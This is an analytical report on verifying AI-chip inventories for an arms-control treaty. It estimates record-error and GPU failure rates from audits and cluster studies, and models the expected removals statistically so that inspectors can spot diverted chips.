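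The Pentagon's acting policy chief objected that perfectly accurate, up-to-date inventories are not feasible in a war. That is a fair objection and a good reason not to apply these delays directly to data centres. But some of the errors had little to do with the fighting. In March 2022 the US Army emailed a list of serials for Stinger gripstocks, the reusable part of the launcher, to the staff who maintain the database. They overlooked the email and entered the serials 14 months later. The next-check dates were wrong because of a software fault that congressional auditors had reported in 2019.

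### Shop stock

Retail records look much worse. DeHoratius and Raman's *Inventory Record Inaccuracy* (2008) examined nearly 370,000 records from 37 shops of one retailer and found that 65% were wrong. Rekik and colleagues also found that about 65% of records were wrong in 11 British supermarkets with about 24,000 products. The median error in the wrong supermarket records was 4 units in one direction and 3 in the other, roughly a third of the stock.

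A retail record is a quantity, such as 12 jars of jam, and it counts as wrong if one jar is missing. A chip record is about a single object. The 65% therefore doesn't mean that 65% of the objects were missing, and it would be a mistake to use it in a test for chips. Shop records also go wrong because customers move things, steal things and pick up the wrong jar. Rekik and colleagues call customers a major cause of discrepancies that is absent in warehouses, although they note that warehouse records are often wrong too.

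The retail studies are still useful for learning what makes errors more or less common. Rekik and colleagues found more errors in products that staff restocked more often. In the older study, auditing reduced errors, and 26.4% of the variation in errors was between product categories, compared with only 2.7% between shops. If chips are similar, having separate error rates for spare and installed boards may matter more than having separate rates for each site.

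### Estimating the rate from a trial audit

There is no published error rate for chip inventories, so inspectors would have to measure it. They could agree with an operator to audit a set of chips for a fixed period, investigate every discrepancy until they know its cause, and divide the number of record errors by the chip-years covered. One chip-year is one chip in the records for one year, so 5,000 chips over six months make 2,500 chip-years.

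Investigating missing chips is the expensive part of the trial, but it is essential. If nobody finds out why a chip is missing, the inspectors cannot tell whether the cause was an error or a diversion. If they count it as an error, a dishonest operator can raise the permitted error rate by diverting chips during the trial. Extra cameras, seals and staff at the trial site would help to rule out diversion.

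A trial that finds no errors still does not prove that the error rate is zero. If a fraction $p$ of all records is wrong, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen records are all correct is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that leaves at least a 5% chance of a clean result satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three: no errors in $n$ records still allows a rate of up to about $3/n$, at 95% confidence.

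In the FBI audit, the auditors asked to see a random sample of 497 weapons and 477 laptops from the records of headquarters and five field offices. The FBI produced all but three and provided confirmation that those three existed. If that counts as no errors in 974, the rule gives an upper limit of 31 errors per 10,000 records. If all three were missing, the limit would be 80 per 10,000.

A sample of nearly a thousand items can have none missing even when many are missing from the whole inventory. The FBI was losing 8 of every 10,000 weapons and at least 17 of every 10,000 laptops each year. Even if a whole year's losses had still been listed in the records, a sample of this size would have contained about one of them on average, and none about 30% of the time.

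The auditors also checked in the opposite direction. They looked up 120 items from the shelves in the records, and traced purchases of 455 weapons and 108 laptops from the payments to the property list. They found no discrepancies. A chip audit needs both kinds of check, because starting from the records will never turn up a chip that nobody entered.

If a trial finds errors, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.7 for one error, 6.3 for two, 7.8 for three and 17 for ten, assuming the errors occur independently.

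For example (all numbers are invented), suppose inspectors follow 20,000 chips for a year and find 11 discrepancies. Four are removals that clerks entered late, two are boards that came back from repair under new serials, and two are book entries with a wrong digit. The inspectors resolve these eight by checking the paperwork and looking at the chips again. The other three are boards that the operator scrapped without telling anyone. The inspectors discover this only because cameras recorded the boards going into the shredder. At a normal inventory, they would be unexplained missing chips.

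The rate of unexplained missing chips is 3 in 20,000, or 1.5 per 10,000 chip-years, with an upper limit of 3.9. In a fleet of 100,000 chips, the inspectors should expect honest mistakes to account for about 15 missing chips a year, and possibly up to 39. If they allow 39 to be fair to the operator and the true number is 15, a diverter could take 24 chips a year without exceeding the allowance. A longer trial would narrow the gap between the estimate and its upper limit. To show that the rate is below 1 per 10,000, the inspectors would need 30,000 chip-years with no unexplained missing chips.

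It may also be wrong to count errors per chip-year, because most of the mistakes in the table at the start of this section happen when a chip moves. If the 20,000 trial chips included 1,000 removals, the three unrecorded ones amount to 0.3% of removals. An owner of 100,000 chips who replaces 10,000 of them in a year should then expect 30 unrecorded removals, instead of the 15 predicted by the rate per chip-year. Inspectors could record both rates and use the rate per removal in years when the owner is replacing a lot of hardware.

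Errors that come in batches also make the rule of three too optimistic. In the Ukraine case, a single overlooked email affected a whole list of gripstocks. If chip errors work like that, 20,000 chips that arrived in 40 deliveries are closer to 40 independent observations than to 20,000, and a trial that found no errors would show only that fewer than about 7% of deliveries go wrong.

### Which of these rates apply to chips

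The table below applies the FBI's rates to a fleet of 100,000 chips. The rates come from the Justice Department's counts and the stock figures above. The right-hand column is an illustration.

| Items and period | Rate per 10,000 a year | Missing chips a year in a fleet of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Laptops lost or stolen, 1999–2002 | About 136 | 1,360 |
| Laptops lost or stolen, 2002–2005 | 17 to 24 | 170 to 240 |
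| Weapons lost or stolen, 2002–2005 | 8 | 80 |
| Weapons lost only, 2002–2005 | 3.4 | 34 |

All of these are higher than the one in 10,000 that the first section used to illustrate innocent absences.

There are good reasons to expect a lower loss rate for AI chips than for the FBI's weapons and laptops. FBI agents carry those items around, and 69 of the 94 stolen weapons were in cars or homes at the time. When the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General later compared the FBI with the Drug Enforcement Administration, it calculated losses per 1,000 agents, which makes sense for things that people carry. AI chips mostly stay in locked buildings. At an illustrative price of $30,000 each, losing 170 chips a year would cost the owner about $5 million, so the owner would probably look into the losses.

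Valuable items can still have poor records. In 2001 the FBI's director warned that losing a laptop with sensitive information could do more harm than losing a weapon, yet auditors later found 10,424 laptops not assigned to any employee. After the auditors asked about these laptops in March 2006, the FBI cut the number to 124 by May. The auditors' attention evidently helped a great deal, which is a problem for trial audits, because clerks who know that inspectors are watching will make fewer mistakes than usual.

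The biggest difference between chips and everything else in this section is that chips can report on themselves. If servers send in the serial numbers of their GPUs every day, the register will show within a day that a board has stopped reporting, which dates any unrecorded removal. A dishonest operator can falsify these reports, but they should still catch most honest mistakes about installed chips. However, a chip can only report while it is running, so the reports miss boards in boxes, on trucks, on the repair bench or in the scrap bin, which are the boards clerks are most likely to get wrong.

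Shops have tried something similar with RFID tags. According to Rekik and colleagues, studies found that the tags reduced record errors substantially but did not eliminate them. A trial for chips could copy the design of Hardgrave and colleagues' *RFID-Enabled Visibility and Retail Inventory Record Inaccuracy* (2013). For 23 weeks, staff in 13 shops physically counted every product in one category each day. Eight shops started using RFID to adjust their records automatically, and the other five did not. With data centres in place of shops, the same design would measure how many errors self-reporting removes.

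Treaty inspectors would also have to decide in advance whether a police report counts as an explanation for a missing chip. A stolen chip is not the operator's mistake, but its location is still unknown. If a police report were enough, an operator could divert chips and report a burglary.

Until somebody runs a trial, a defensible guess is that 1 to 20 of every 10,000 chips will be missing without explanation each year, with installed chips near the bottom of that range and chips in storage or repair near the top. At those rates, a fleet of 100,000 chips would have 10 to 200 such chips a year even if none were diverted.

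## Chip failure as a random loss: the binomial and Poisson models

Besides checking serial numbers, inspectors need to test whether the number of chips an operator claims to have scrapped is believable. If a data centre with 10,000 chips reports 240 as failed and destroyed, inspectors need to know how many failures to expect in a year and how far an honest total could differ from that by chance. The binomial and Poisson models describe the chance variation well, but the expected number depends on a removal rate that hardly anyone has published.

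### The binomial model

Suppose a fleet has $N$ chips when the period starts, and each of them leaves for good during the period with probability $p$, whatever happens to the others. The number of removals, $K$, then has a binomial distribution:

$$P(K = k) = \binom{N}{k} p^k (1-p)^{N-k}$$

To find the mean and variance, give each chip a score of 1 if it leaves and 0 if it stays. The average score is $p$. Since 0 and 1 are their own squares, the average squared score is also $p$, so the variance of one score is $p - p^2 = p(1-p)$. Means add up across chips, and variances do too if the chips fail independently, so

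$$\text{mean} = Np, \qquad \text{variance} = Np(1-p)$$

With 10,000 chips and $p = 2\%$, the mean is 200 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{196} = 14$, as the first section assumed. If each removal lacks proof of destruction with probability $q$, the number of unproven removals is also binomial, with $pq$ in place of $p$. The first section's standard deviation of 7 comes from this distribution.

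The standard deviation of the number of failures grows only with the square root of the fleet size. A million chips failing at the same rate would lose 20,000 a year, give or take 140, so the relative uncertainty falls from 7% to 0.7%. Sigma-MUF, the equivalent uncertainty for nuclear material, grows in proportion to the size of the plant. The 0.7% figure assumes that chips fail independently. If a bad batch or a cooling fault made thousands fail at once, the uncertainty would be larger because the failures would be correlated, like the errors in weighing drums on a badly calibrated scale.

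### Chips of different ages

Few fleets consist of identical chips. New boards may have faults that the factory missed, old boards wear out, and a board that arrived in November has had only two months in which to fail. If chip $i$ leaves with its own probability $p_i$, the total has a Poisson-binomial distribution. Its mean is the sum of the $p_i$, and its variance is

$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i) = N\bar p(1-\bar p) - \sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2$$

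where $\bar p$ is the average probability. The last term is never negative, so a mixed fleet varies slightly less than a uniform one with the same average. That may seem backwards. But if 2% of the chips were certain to die and the others certain to survive, the total would not vary at all.

In practice the difference in standard deviation is tiny. Suppose a fleet has 2,000 new chips with a 6% chance of removal, 6,000 middle-aged chips with 1%, and 2,000 old ones with 5%. The expected total is 280 removals, and the standard deviation is 16.3, against 16.5 for a uniform fleet at 2.8%. The mix of ages matters because it changes the expected total. Inspectors who ignored the ages and assumed 2% for every chip would expect 200 removals, which is 80 too few, or about five standard deviations.

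Engineers describe ageing with a hazard rate $h(t)$, the rate at which chips of age $t$ fail among those still working. A chip that has reached age $a$ fails within the next period of length $T$ with probability

$$p = 1 - \exp\left(-\int_a^{a+T} h(t)\,dt\right)$$

A common choice is the Weibull hazard, $h(t) = (\beta/\eta)(t/\eta)^{\beta-1}$, where $\eta$ sets the time scale and $\beta$ the shape. The hazard falls with age if $\beta < 1$, stays constant if $\beta = 1$ and rises if $\beta > 1$. The table gives three invented fleets that each lose 4% of their chips in the first year.

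| Shape $\beta$ | Year 1 | Year 2, of survivors | Year 3, of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (early faults) | 4.0% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| 1 (no ageing) | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 (wear) | 4.0% | 11.5% | 18.5% |

An inspector who estimated the failure rate from the first year would expect 400 failures among 10,000 chips in their third year, but the true expected number could be 130 or 1,850. No published study of current AI chips reports removals by age, so the shape of the failure curve is a guess. Older GPUs in the Titan supercomputer failed in large numbers after some years of service, so it is risky to assume that the rate stays constant.

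### The Poisson limit

In the conference talk *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers*, NVIDIA engineers Hoffman and Smith (2026) wrote that with more than 10,000 GPUs a 0.01% failure rate is "a daily guarantee". They offered the rate as an illustration and gave no data. If it means 0.01% of GPUs a day, a fleet of exactly 10,000 averages one failure a day, but a failure on any given day is far from guaranteed. The chance that nothing fails that day is $(1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000}$, or about 37%.

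That number is very close to $e^{-1}$, and the reason is the Poisson limit. Write $\lambda = Np$ for the expected number of failures and rearrange the binomial formula:

$$P(K=k) = \frac{N(N-1)\cdots(N-k+1)}{N^k}\cdot\frac{\lambda^k}{k!}\cdot\left(1-\frac{\lambda}{N}\right)^{N}\cdot\left(1-\frac{\lambda}{N}\right)^{-k}$$

Let $N$ grow while $\lambda$ and $k$ stay fixed. The first and last factors tend to 1, the third tends to $e^{-\lambda}$, and what remains is the Poisson distribution:

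$$P(K=k) = \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

The Poisson distribution's mean and variance are both $\lambda$. In the engineers' example, where $\lambda$ is 1, the formula gives a 37% chance of no failures in a day, 37% of exactly one, 18% of two and 8% of more. At 30,000 GPUs, $\lambda$ is 3 and the chance of a day without failures falls to 5%. The rule of three from the trial audit follows from the same calculation. If no events are observed, the 95% upper bound on the expected number is about 3.

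The Poisson model needs only the expected number of failures, which makes it convenient for a fleet that changes during the year. The first section's data centre grew from 10,000 chips to 11,260 on its books. If chips arrived and left evenly over the year, it had about 10,630 chip-years of exposure, and a constant failure rate of 2% a year gives 213 expected failures. The binomial model would need a separate failure probability for every chip that arrived or left partway through the year.

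Lucien Le Cam proved in 1960 how large the error of the approximation can be, even when the probabilities differ from chip to chip:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\left|P(K=k) - \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}\right| \le 2\sum_i p_i^2$$

The two models' probabilities for any event, such as "at least 250 removals", differ by at most $\sum p_i^2$. For a single chip, the binomial with $N = 1$ gives a probability $p$ of one removal, and the Poisson formula gives $pe^{-p}$. The difference, $p(1-e^{-p})$, is the largest for any event and is at most $p^2$. For independent chips, the difference for the total number of removals is at most the sum of the single-chip differences.

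In the previous section's invented trial, 1.5 of every 10,000 chips went missing through honest mistakes each year. For a fleet of 100,000 chips at that rate, the bound is 0.002, so inspectors can safely use the Poisson formula for unexplained missing chips.

The bound is useless for scrap. For 10,000 chips, each with a 4% chance of being scrapped, it comes to 16, but two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. Barbour and Hall published a sharper version in 1984 that divides the sum by $\lambda$ when $\lambda$ is above 1, which lowers the bound to 0.04. The actual gap is about 0.01 for the event on which the two models differ most.

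For 10,000 chips at a 4% failure rate, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{384} = 19.6$ under the binomial model and $\sqrt{400} = 20$ under the Poisson model, a difference of 2%, or less than half a chip. By comparison, if the true rate is 5% instead of 4%, the expected number of failures rises by 100. The choice between the models therefore matters little at this rate, and the Poisson model errs slightly in the operator's favour. At a rate of 24% a year, however, the Poisson standard deviation is 15% too large, and inspectors should use the binomial.

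### Errors, interruptions, swaps, repairs and scrapping

Engineers use the word "failure" for events that have very different consequences for a chip account.

| Event | What happens | Effect on the chip balance |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable error | The GPU logs a fault and works again, sometimes after a reset | None |
| Job interruption | A training run stops and restarts, perhaps without the faulty server | None |
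| Board swap | A technician puts a spare in the slot and the faulty board on a shelf | None, since both boards are still on site |
| Repair | The board goes to the manufacturer, and the same board or a substitute comes back | One shipment out, then one receipt in |
| Permanent scrapping | The operator destroys the chip | Claimed scrap rises by one |

A dead chip left in its rack still counts in the inventory balance, and some operators have reason to leave it there. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built by Huawei engineers, that keeps a language model running when one of the company's AI chips fails. The software redistributes the work and treats the dead chip as unreachable, although the chip is still in the machine and may never rejoin the others.

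Repairs need more care than the table suggests, because a board may hold several chips. Many AI servers have eight GPUs on one baseboard, so if one GPU fails and the board goes back to the manufacturer, eight serial numbers may leave the site, and some may not come back.

### Interruptions in Meta's training runs

The largest recent data set comes from Meta. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs. In this kind of training, every GPU has to be working at once, so one fault stops the whole job. The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day and still spent 95% to 97% of its time on useful training. Assuming eight GPUs per server, that is about 10.5 interruptions a year for every 100 GPUs.

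The engineers' counts of interruptions by cause add up to 678. The GPU's main memory caused 155, faulty GPU computation 50, and two minor types of GPU fault another 9. These 214 make up 32% of the total. Other causes included software bugs, network cables, host maintenance and a fatal firmware bug in storage drives. On the same eight-GPU assumption, interruptions attributed to the GPU itself come to 3.3 a year per 100 GPUs.

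Even that figure counts stoppages, not replaced GPUs. Meta's software automatically removed faulty servers from the job, but the paper does not give the number of GPUs that technicians then replaced. The stoppages were also not independent. Wrong numerical results, including silent errors that corrupt a calculation without crashing it, caused 37 interruptions, and the engineers traced all 37 to seven servers. An inspector who counted each interruption as a separate failed server would overstate the number of failed servers by a factor of about five.

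### Replacements on Delta and in a second-hand cluster

Only two of the studies have both errors and replacements for the same machines. The better one, *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), uses the logs of Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. The data cover 448 A100 GPUs over 895 days and 608 H100 GPUs, the next NVIDIA generation, over 146 days. To avoid counting one fault many times, the researchers merged identical messages that a GPU logged within five seconds of each other.

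After merging, the A100s had 14,821 critical errors, and the staff replaced four of the GPUs, all because they would not start. The H100s had 1,821 errors, and the staff replaced two, both after memory faults that the GPU could not repair by switching to its spare memory rows. That is about 3,700 logged errors per replaced A100 and 900 per replaced H100. Most of the errors came from the unit that manages memory access, which can also raise an error when a user's program asks for an invalid address. Others took a reset or a reboot to clear. One machine returned to service after a 23-hour recovery.

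The A100s had 1,098 GPU-years of exposure and the H100s 243, so the annual replacement rates are 0.36% and 0.82%. There are too few replacements to show that H100s fail more often. If both generations had the same rate, the H100s would still account for two or more of the six replacements about 30% of the time. With the method from the trial audit, the upper limits on the annual rates at 95% confidence are 0.8% for the A100s and 2.6% for the H100s.

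Delta's rates could be low partly because its GPUs were often idle. Its A100s were busy 51% of the time on average and its H100s 41%, while a company training a large model would try to keep its GPUs much busier. The H100 data also cover only the first months of service, so early faults may inflate the H100 rate, and it is too soon to see the effects of wear.

The other study, *DumpsterCluster* (2026), covers a cluster of 128 V100s, a much older GPU that NVIDIA introduced in 2017 and that the cluster's builders value at $60 each. The cluster had 58 incidents in one year. Fifty were recoverable, and the other eight needed new parts: five processors, two network cards and one GPU. The paper's annual "device failure rate" of 6.25% is eight parts of any kind divided by 128 GPUs. For the GPUs alone the rate is one in 128, or 0.8%, with an upper limit of 3.7%.

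A chip that cost $60 second-hand could still serve LLaMA-70B, a large language model. For a chip treaty, this matters more than the failure rate, because an owner may retire a chip that still works.

### Crashed hosts at IBM

Hardware failure rates are often cited as 2% to 5% of machines a month. Li and colleagues, for example, give this as the share of nodes with hardware failures, a figure that apparently comes from IBM. IBM's original paper, *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024), reports that an average of about 2% of hosts crashed each month over two years, and as many as 5% in the worst case. The commonly cited range treats that worst case as the upper end of normal.

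The average equals about 24 crashes a year per 100 hosts, each with eight GPUs. The main cause was failure of the board that carries the GPUs, followed by failure of the links between GPUs. In both cases, IBM had to take the system out of the cluster until someone, usually the vendor, fixed or replaced it. Faulty memory modules in the host also caused crashes, but IBM's own staff could replace those quickly.

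If every crash had sent all eight GPUs to the vendor, about 24% of the chips would have left the site for repair each year. If every crash had been due to one bad GPU, about 3% of the chips would have gone bad each year. Some crashes had nothing to do with GPUs, so neither assumption is quite right. IBM's paper does not give the number of boards that came back or of GPUs that were beyond repair.

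The table gives roughly comparable rates for these studies, calculated from the published counts. The Meta row assumes eight GPUs per server.

| Fleet | Event | Events a year |
|---|---|---|
| Delta, A100s (Cui and colleagues) | Critical error in the logs | 1,350 per 100 GPUs |
| Delta, H100s (Cui and colleagues) | Critical error in the logs | 750 per 100 GPUs |
| 128 V100s (*DumpsterCluster*) | Incident that affected service | 45 per 100 GPUs |
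| IBM (*The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development*) | Host crash | 24 per 100 hosts |
| Meta (Salpekar and colleagues) | Job interruption | 10.5 per 100 GPUs |
| Delta, H100s (Cui and colleagues) | GPU replaced | 0.8 per 100 GPUs |
| 128 V100s (*DumpsterCluster*) | GPU replaced | 0.8 per 100 GPUs |
| Delta, A100s (Cui and colleagues) | GPU replaced | 0.4 per 100 GPUs |

### The 9% claim

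People often repeat that about 9% of data-centre GPUs fail each year. The figure most likely comes from an earlier Meta run, which trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), a data storage paper that summarises the run second-hand, reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. It attributes 30% of them to GPUs and the links between them, and 17% to GPU memory.

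A rate of 419 interruptions in 54 days is equivalent to about 2,830 a year, or 17 per 100 GPUs. The 47% that involved GPUs, links or memory come to about 8 per 100. Reaching exactly 9% would require counting 218 of the 419 interruptions (52%) as GPU failures, which a slightly different sorting of the causes could produce. The match is close enough to make this a plausible source of the 9% figure, but nobody has confirmed it.

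If that is the source, the 9% is a rate of job interruptions that people have relabelled as a rate of dead chips. The relabelling assumes that every interruption involved a different GPU and that the GPU never worked again. In Meta's later run, 37 interruptions came from seven servers, which contradicts the first assumption. Delta's logs make the second look very doubtful.

The error would be serious in a treaty. An owner of 100,000 chips who loses 0.5% a year to failure has 500 failed chips after a year. If inspectors thought 9% was normal, the owner could also report 8,500 working chips as scrap, and the total of 9,000 would not stand out.

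### Warranty claims

NVIDIA repairs or replaces faulty products under warranty, so its accounts might seem a better guide to chip failures than other people's logs. *Discrete GPU Warranty Expenses* (2026), an analysis of company filings by the trade newsletter Warranty Week, reports that NVIDIA paid $81 million in warranty claims in 2024 and $894 million in 2025. Claims rose from 0.17% of product sales in the first quarter of 2025 to 0.90% in the fourth.

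Some of these figures are inconsistent. In the first quarter of 2025 NVIDIA set aside $428 million for future claims, which Warranty Week reports as 0.92% of sales, so sales must have been about $47 billion. The $147 million of claims in that quarter would be 0.32% of sales, almost twice the published 0.17%. The same calculation does give 0.90% for the fourth quarter, and it gives about 0.5% for the whole year.

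Even the correct percentage would measure the cost of repairs and replacements relative to revenue, not a share of chips. In a fast-growing company, most products under warranty date from earlier periods with lower sales, so dividing by current sales makes the rate look too small. NVIDIA's sales also include gaming cards, and a claim may end with the repaired board going back to its owner. Warranty Week attributes part of the rise to more expensive repairs. The figures still show that claims can grow elevenfold in one year, which is a problem for any inspector who estimates this year's rate from last year's.

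### The operator's decision to remove a chip

Removing a chip is partly the operator's choice, but the models treat it as a random event. Delta's staff replace GPUs that repeatedly run out of spare memory rows, while another operator might tolerate those faults or replace the GPUs sooner.

Software that predicts faults can let operators replace GPUs before they fail. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, uses for this. In tests, the median warning came 17 to 36 hours before the fault. In production, operators confirmed 80% of the alerts for one type of memory fault within two days. An operator who replaced every GPU that triggered an alert would therefore remove some that had no fault, or no fault yet. Only 41% of ByteDance's maintenance tickets were for hardware faults, while 46%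 were for software faults and 13% for problems with the building or its environment.

Inspectors could deal with this by agreeing on a written rule for when a chip counts as dead and by testing a sample of the chips before the operator destroys them. Retired chips need a separate line in the account because an owner who replaces a whole generation of GPUs may scrap 10,000 in one month, and inspectors can't use a failure rate to judge whether that number is reasonable.

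### Annual removal rates

The two studies with replacement counts report seven replaced GPUs over 1,470 GPU-years, a rate of 0.5% a year. If all the fleets had the same rate, it would probably lie between 0.2% and 0.9%. But the fleets are all small, and none belongs to a company that trains large models around the clock.

For heavily used fleets, the evidence is indirect. Meta had 3.3 interruptions from GPU faults per 100 GPUs a year, and IBM had about 3 crashes per 100, if each was due to one bad GPU. The upper limit for the V100 cluster is 3.7%. These figures are close partly by chance, since each depends on a different rough assumption, but they make 4% a reasonable upper end for now.

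A defensible range for chips that fail and never return is therefore 0.2% to 4% a year, or 200 to 4,000 chips in a fleet of 100,000. The binomial standard deviation is 14 chips at the bottom of the range and 62 at the top. Boards that leave for repair and come back could be several times more numerous, up to 24% a year based on IBM's data if whole boards are sent out.

No large operator has published how many GPUs it scraps, or how many return from repair under a new serial number. Meta evidently has some of this information. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman et al., 2026) lists a "hardware-swap rate" among the measures the company tracks for its NVIDIA and AMD GPUs, separate from its rates for training failures and unplanned downtime, but gives no value for it. NVIDIA must also know how many boards customers send back, by model and probably by age. A treaty could require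 both companies to share these counts with inspectors.

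## Shared causes of failure and uncertain failure rates

For 100,000 chips with a 4% removal rate, the binomial model predicts 4,000 removals a year with a standard deviation of only 62. That standard deviation is right only if chips fail independently and inspectors know the rate exactly. If either assumption is wrong, the count varies more than the binomial or Poisson model predicts, which statisticians call overdispersion. The best-documented example among GPUs is Titan, a supercomputer in which thousands of GPUs failed, mostly because of one type of resistor.

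### What happened to Titan's GPUs

Titan ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee from 2012 to 2019. It held 18,688 NVIDIA K20X GPUs in 200 cabinets, arranged in 8 rows of 25. It had hardware trouble from the start. According to HotHardware's *Solder Problems Trip Up Titan Supercomputer, Delay Final Certification*, it completed only 92% to 93% of its jobs in a 14-day stress test that required 95%.

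*Reliability Lessons Learned From GPU Experience With The Titan Supercomputer*, by Tiwari, Gupta and colleagues, analyzes logs from the quiet period that followed, June 2013 to February 2015. It reports about one double-bit error, a memory fault that a GPU can detect but not correct, every 160 hours across the whole machine, with no bursts. Staff took each affected card out of production and tested it in a separate cluster. At that rate they would remove about 55 cards a year, or 0.3% of the total, with a Poisson standard deviation of 7.

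Around the start of 2016, Titan's GPUs began to fail much faster. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* attributes the failures to silver sulfide corrosion on a resistor on the GPU boards. The corrosion eventually broke the circuit permanently, and staff had to replace the GPU. At worst, Titan lost several nodes a day, each with one GPU. Even three a day would be about 1,100 a year, or 20 times the earlier rate. An inspector who had estimated the rate from the quiet years would have expected 55 removals a year, give or take 7, and would have had good reason to suspect a large diversion.

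Min, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, analysed the 19,319 GPUs that Oak Ridge installed before 2016. Double-bit errors accounted for 3,093 failures, and another 1,127 GPUs went "off the bus", meaning that the host computer lost its connection to the GPU. In total, 4,220 GPUs (22%) failed over about six years of production, or roughly 4% a year, which is the top of the range suggested for modern chips. The rate changed so much over time that this average is a poor guide to any particular year.

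Many more GPUs were also removed than failed. Engineers reworked Titan's GPUs three times, twice to fix the mechanical assembly and once to fix the circuit boards. More than 30,000 GPUs, each with its own serial number, served in the 18,688 positions, so more than 11,000 must have left before Titan shut down. Few of the GPUs installed from 2016 onwards failed, so about 7,000 GPUs probably left without either of the main failures, which no failure model would have predicted. Most likely, the laboratory replaced suspect boards before they failed, although some GPUs may have come back from rework under new serial numbers.

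Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *SMC 2021 Data Challenge* describes how staff could remove a failed GPU from Titan for good, or repair it and install it in a different position. Serial numbers were essential for tracking these changes, because a count of removals alone would have included some GPUs more than once.

### How location affected the failures

The failures were concentrated in some of Titan's cabinets. *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (Clark, Min and colleagues, 2025) examines off-the-bus failures in the older batch of GPUs. About 6% of these GPUs failed this way overall, but in some cabinets more than 15% did. A cabinet held about 97 of them on average. If each had independently had a 6% chance of failing this way, fewer than one cabinet in 1,000 would have passed 15%, and Titan had only 200 cabinets.

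Heat is the likely reason. Each cabinet had three cages of GPUs stacked vertically and was cooled from below. Tiwari and colleagues found that GPUs in the top cage were on average more than 10°F hotter than those in the bottom cage. In the model by Clark and colleagues, a GPU in the bottom cage typically lasted 1.9 times as long as one in the top cage. The statistical models support the heat explanation but don't prove it, because they used position as a stand-in for temperature.

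Min and colleagues also estimated how much a cabinet's place in the room mattered after allowing for positions inside the cabinet. They found that the same places were bad for both types of failure, with a correlation of 0.92. Moving to a location that was worse by one standard deviation shortened a GPU's life by only about 12%, but this had a large effect on the failure rate. For off-the-bus failures the fitted Weibull shape was about 5, which means that the GPUs wore out abruptly. With a shape of 5, a 12% shorter life makes the failure rate at a given age about 1.9 times as high:

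$$e^{0.13 \times 5} \approx 1.9$$

where 0.13 is the standard deviation of the location effect on the logarithm of lifetime.

The position of a cabinet in Titan's network also mattered. The scheduling software usually gave a job to a block of cabinets that were close together in the network, though not always on the floor, so GPUs in the same block worked hard at the same time. Clark and colleagues compared a model that used only physical distance with one that also used network distance, and the data strongly favoured the second. Physical location seemed to matter more than network position, but the probability of that under the model was only 73%.

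### What is known about newer chips

Titan's GPUs were designed more than a decade ago, and nothing suggests that current AI chips have the same resistor problem. But published evidence suggests that their failures are also unevenly distributed. *AIReSim* (2026), a paper on a simulator of failures in AI clusters, distinguishes random failures from systematic ones and cites earlier work in which a small share of servers caused most of the systematic failures.

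Failure rates can also change within one company. At Meta, faulty GPU computation used to be the main cause of interruptions in large training runs. It fell to fourth after engineers fixed specific faults and isolated faulty GPUs more aggressively, according to Salpekar and colleagues.

Differences between GPU generations are harder to interpret. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering training jobs after faults, cites a production study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as A100s, perhaps because they have more memory. H100s don't necessarily die 3.2 times as often, because a newer GPU can often contain such an error, so that the program crashes but the GPU needs no repair. In 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, restarting on the same hardware solved 22.7% of failures, while in a smaller study of 256 GPUs it solved 73%.

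*SSH-Net* (Min, Wang and Chen, 2026) still used Titan's records to test a new neural network for predicting GPU failures. Without similar records for newer chips, nobody outside the large operators can say how overdispersed removals are in a modern fleet, so the effect sizes below are illustrative.

### An uncertain rate: the beta-binomial

Suppose that inspectors do not know the removal rate $p$ exactly. Their best estimate is $\mu$, and their uncertainty about it has standard deviation $s$. The number of removals $K$ then varies for two reasons. Chance makes it vary around $Np$ whatever the rate is, and $Np$ itself may be higher or lower than expected. The two variances add:

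$$\text{Var}(K) = E[Np(1-p)] + \text{Var}(Np) = N\mu(1-\mu) + N(N-1)s^2$$

The first term on the right is the ordinary binomial variance. If $s$ is zero, the second term disappears.

For 100,000 chips with $\mu$ = 4% and $s$ = 1 percentage point, the first term is 3,840 and the second is almost exactly a million. The standard deviation is therefore 1,002, instead of the 62 that the first term alone would give. An $s$ of 1 percentage point is not especially pessimistic, since the standard deviation of the rate would be 1.1 points if every rate from 0.2% to 4% were equally likely.

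To get the whole distribution of $K$, and not only its variance, inspectors have to choose a distribution for $p$. The usual choice is the beta distribution, which has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and takes values between 0 and 1. Averaging the binomial over it gives the beta-binomial distribution:

$$P(K=k) = \binom{N}{k}\frac{B(k+a,\; N-k+b)}{B(a,b)}$$

where $B$ is the beta function. In the example $a$ is about 15 and $b$ about 368. These numbers have a helpful interpretation. Knowing that the rate is 4%, give or take one point, is roughly as informative as having watched 383 chips for a year and seen 15 of them leave. Put that way, it is a small amount of evidence to judge a fleet of 100,000.

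The same model implies that chip failures are correlated, because if the failure rate turns out to be high, it is high for every chip. In the example, the correlation between any two chips is $s^2/[\mu(1-\mu)]$, or 0.0026. Nobody would notice this correlation in a few hundred chips, but in a fleet of 100,000 it multiplies the variance of the number of failures by 261.

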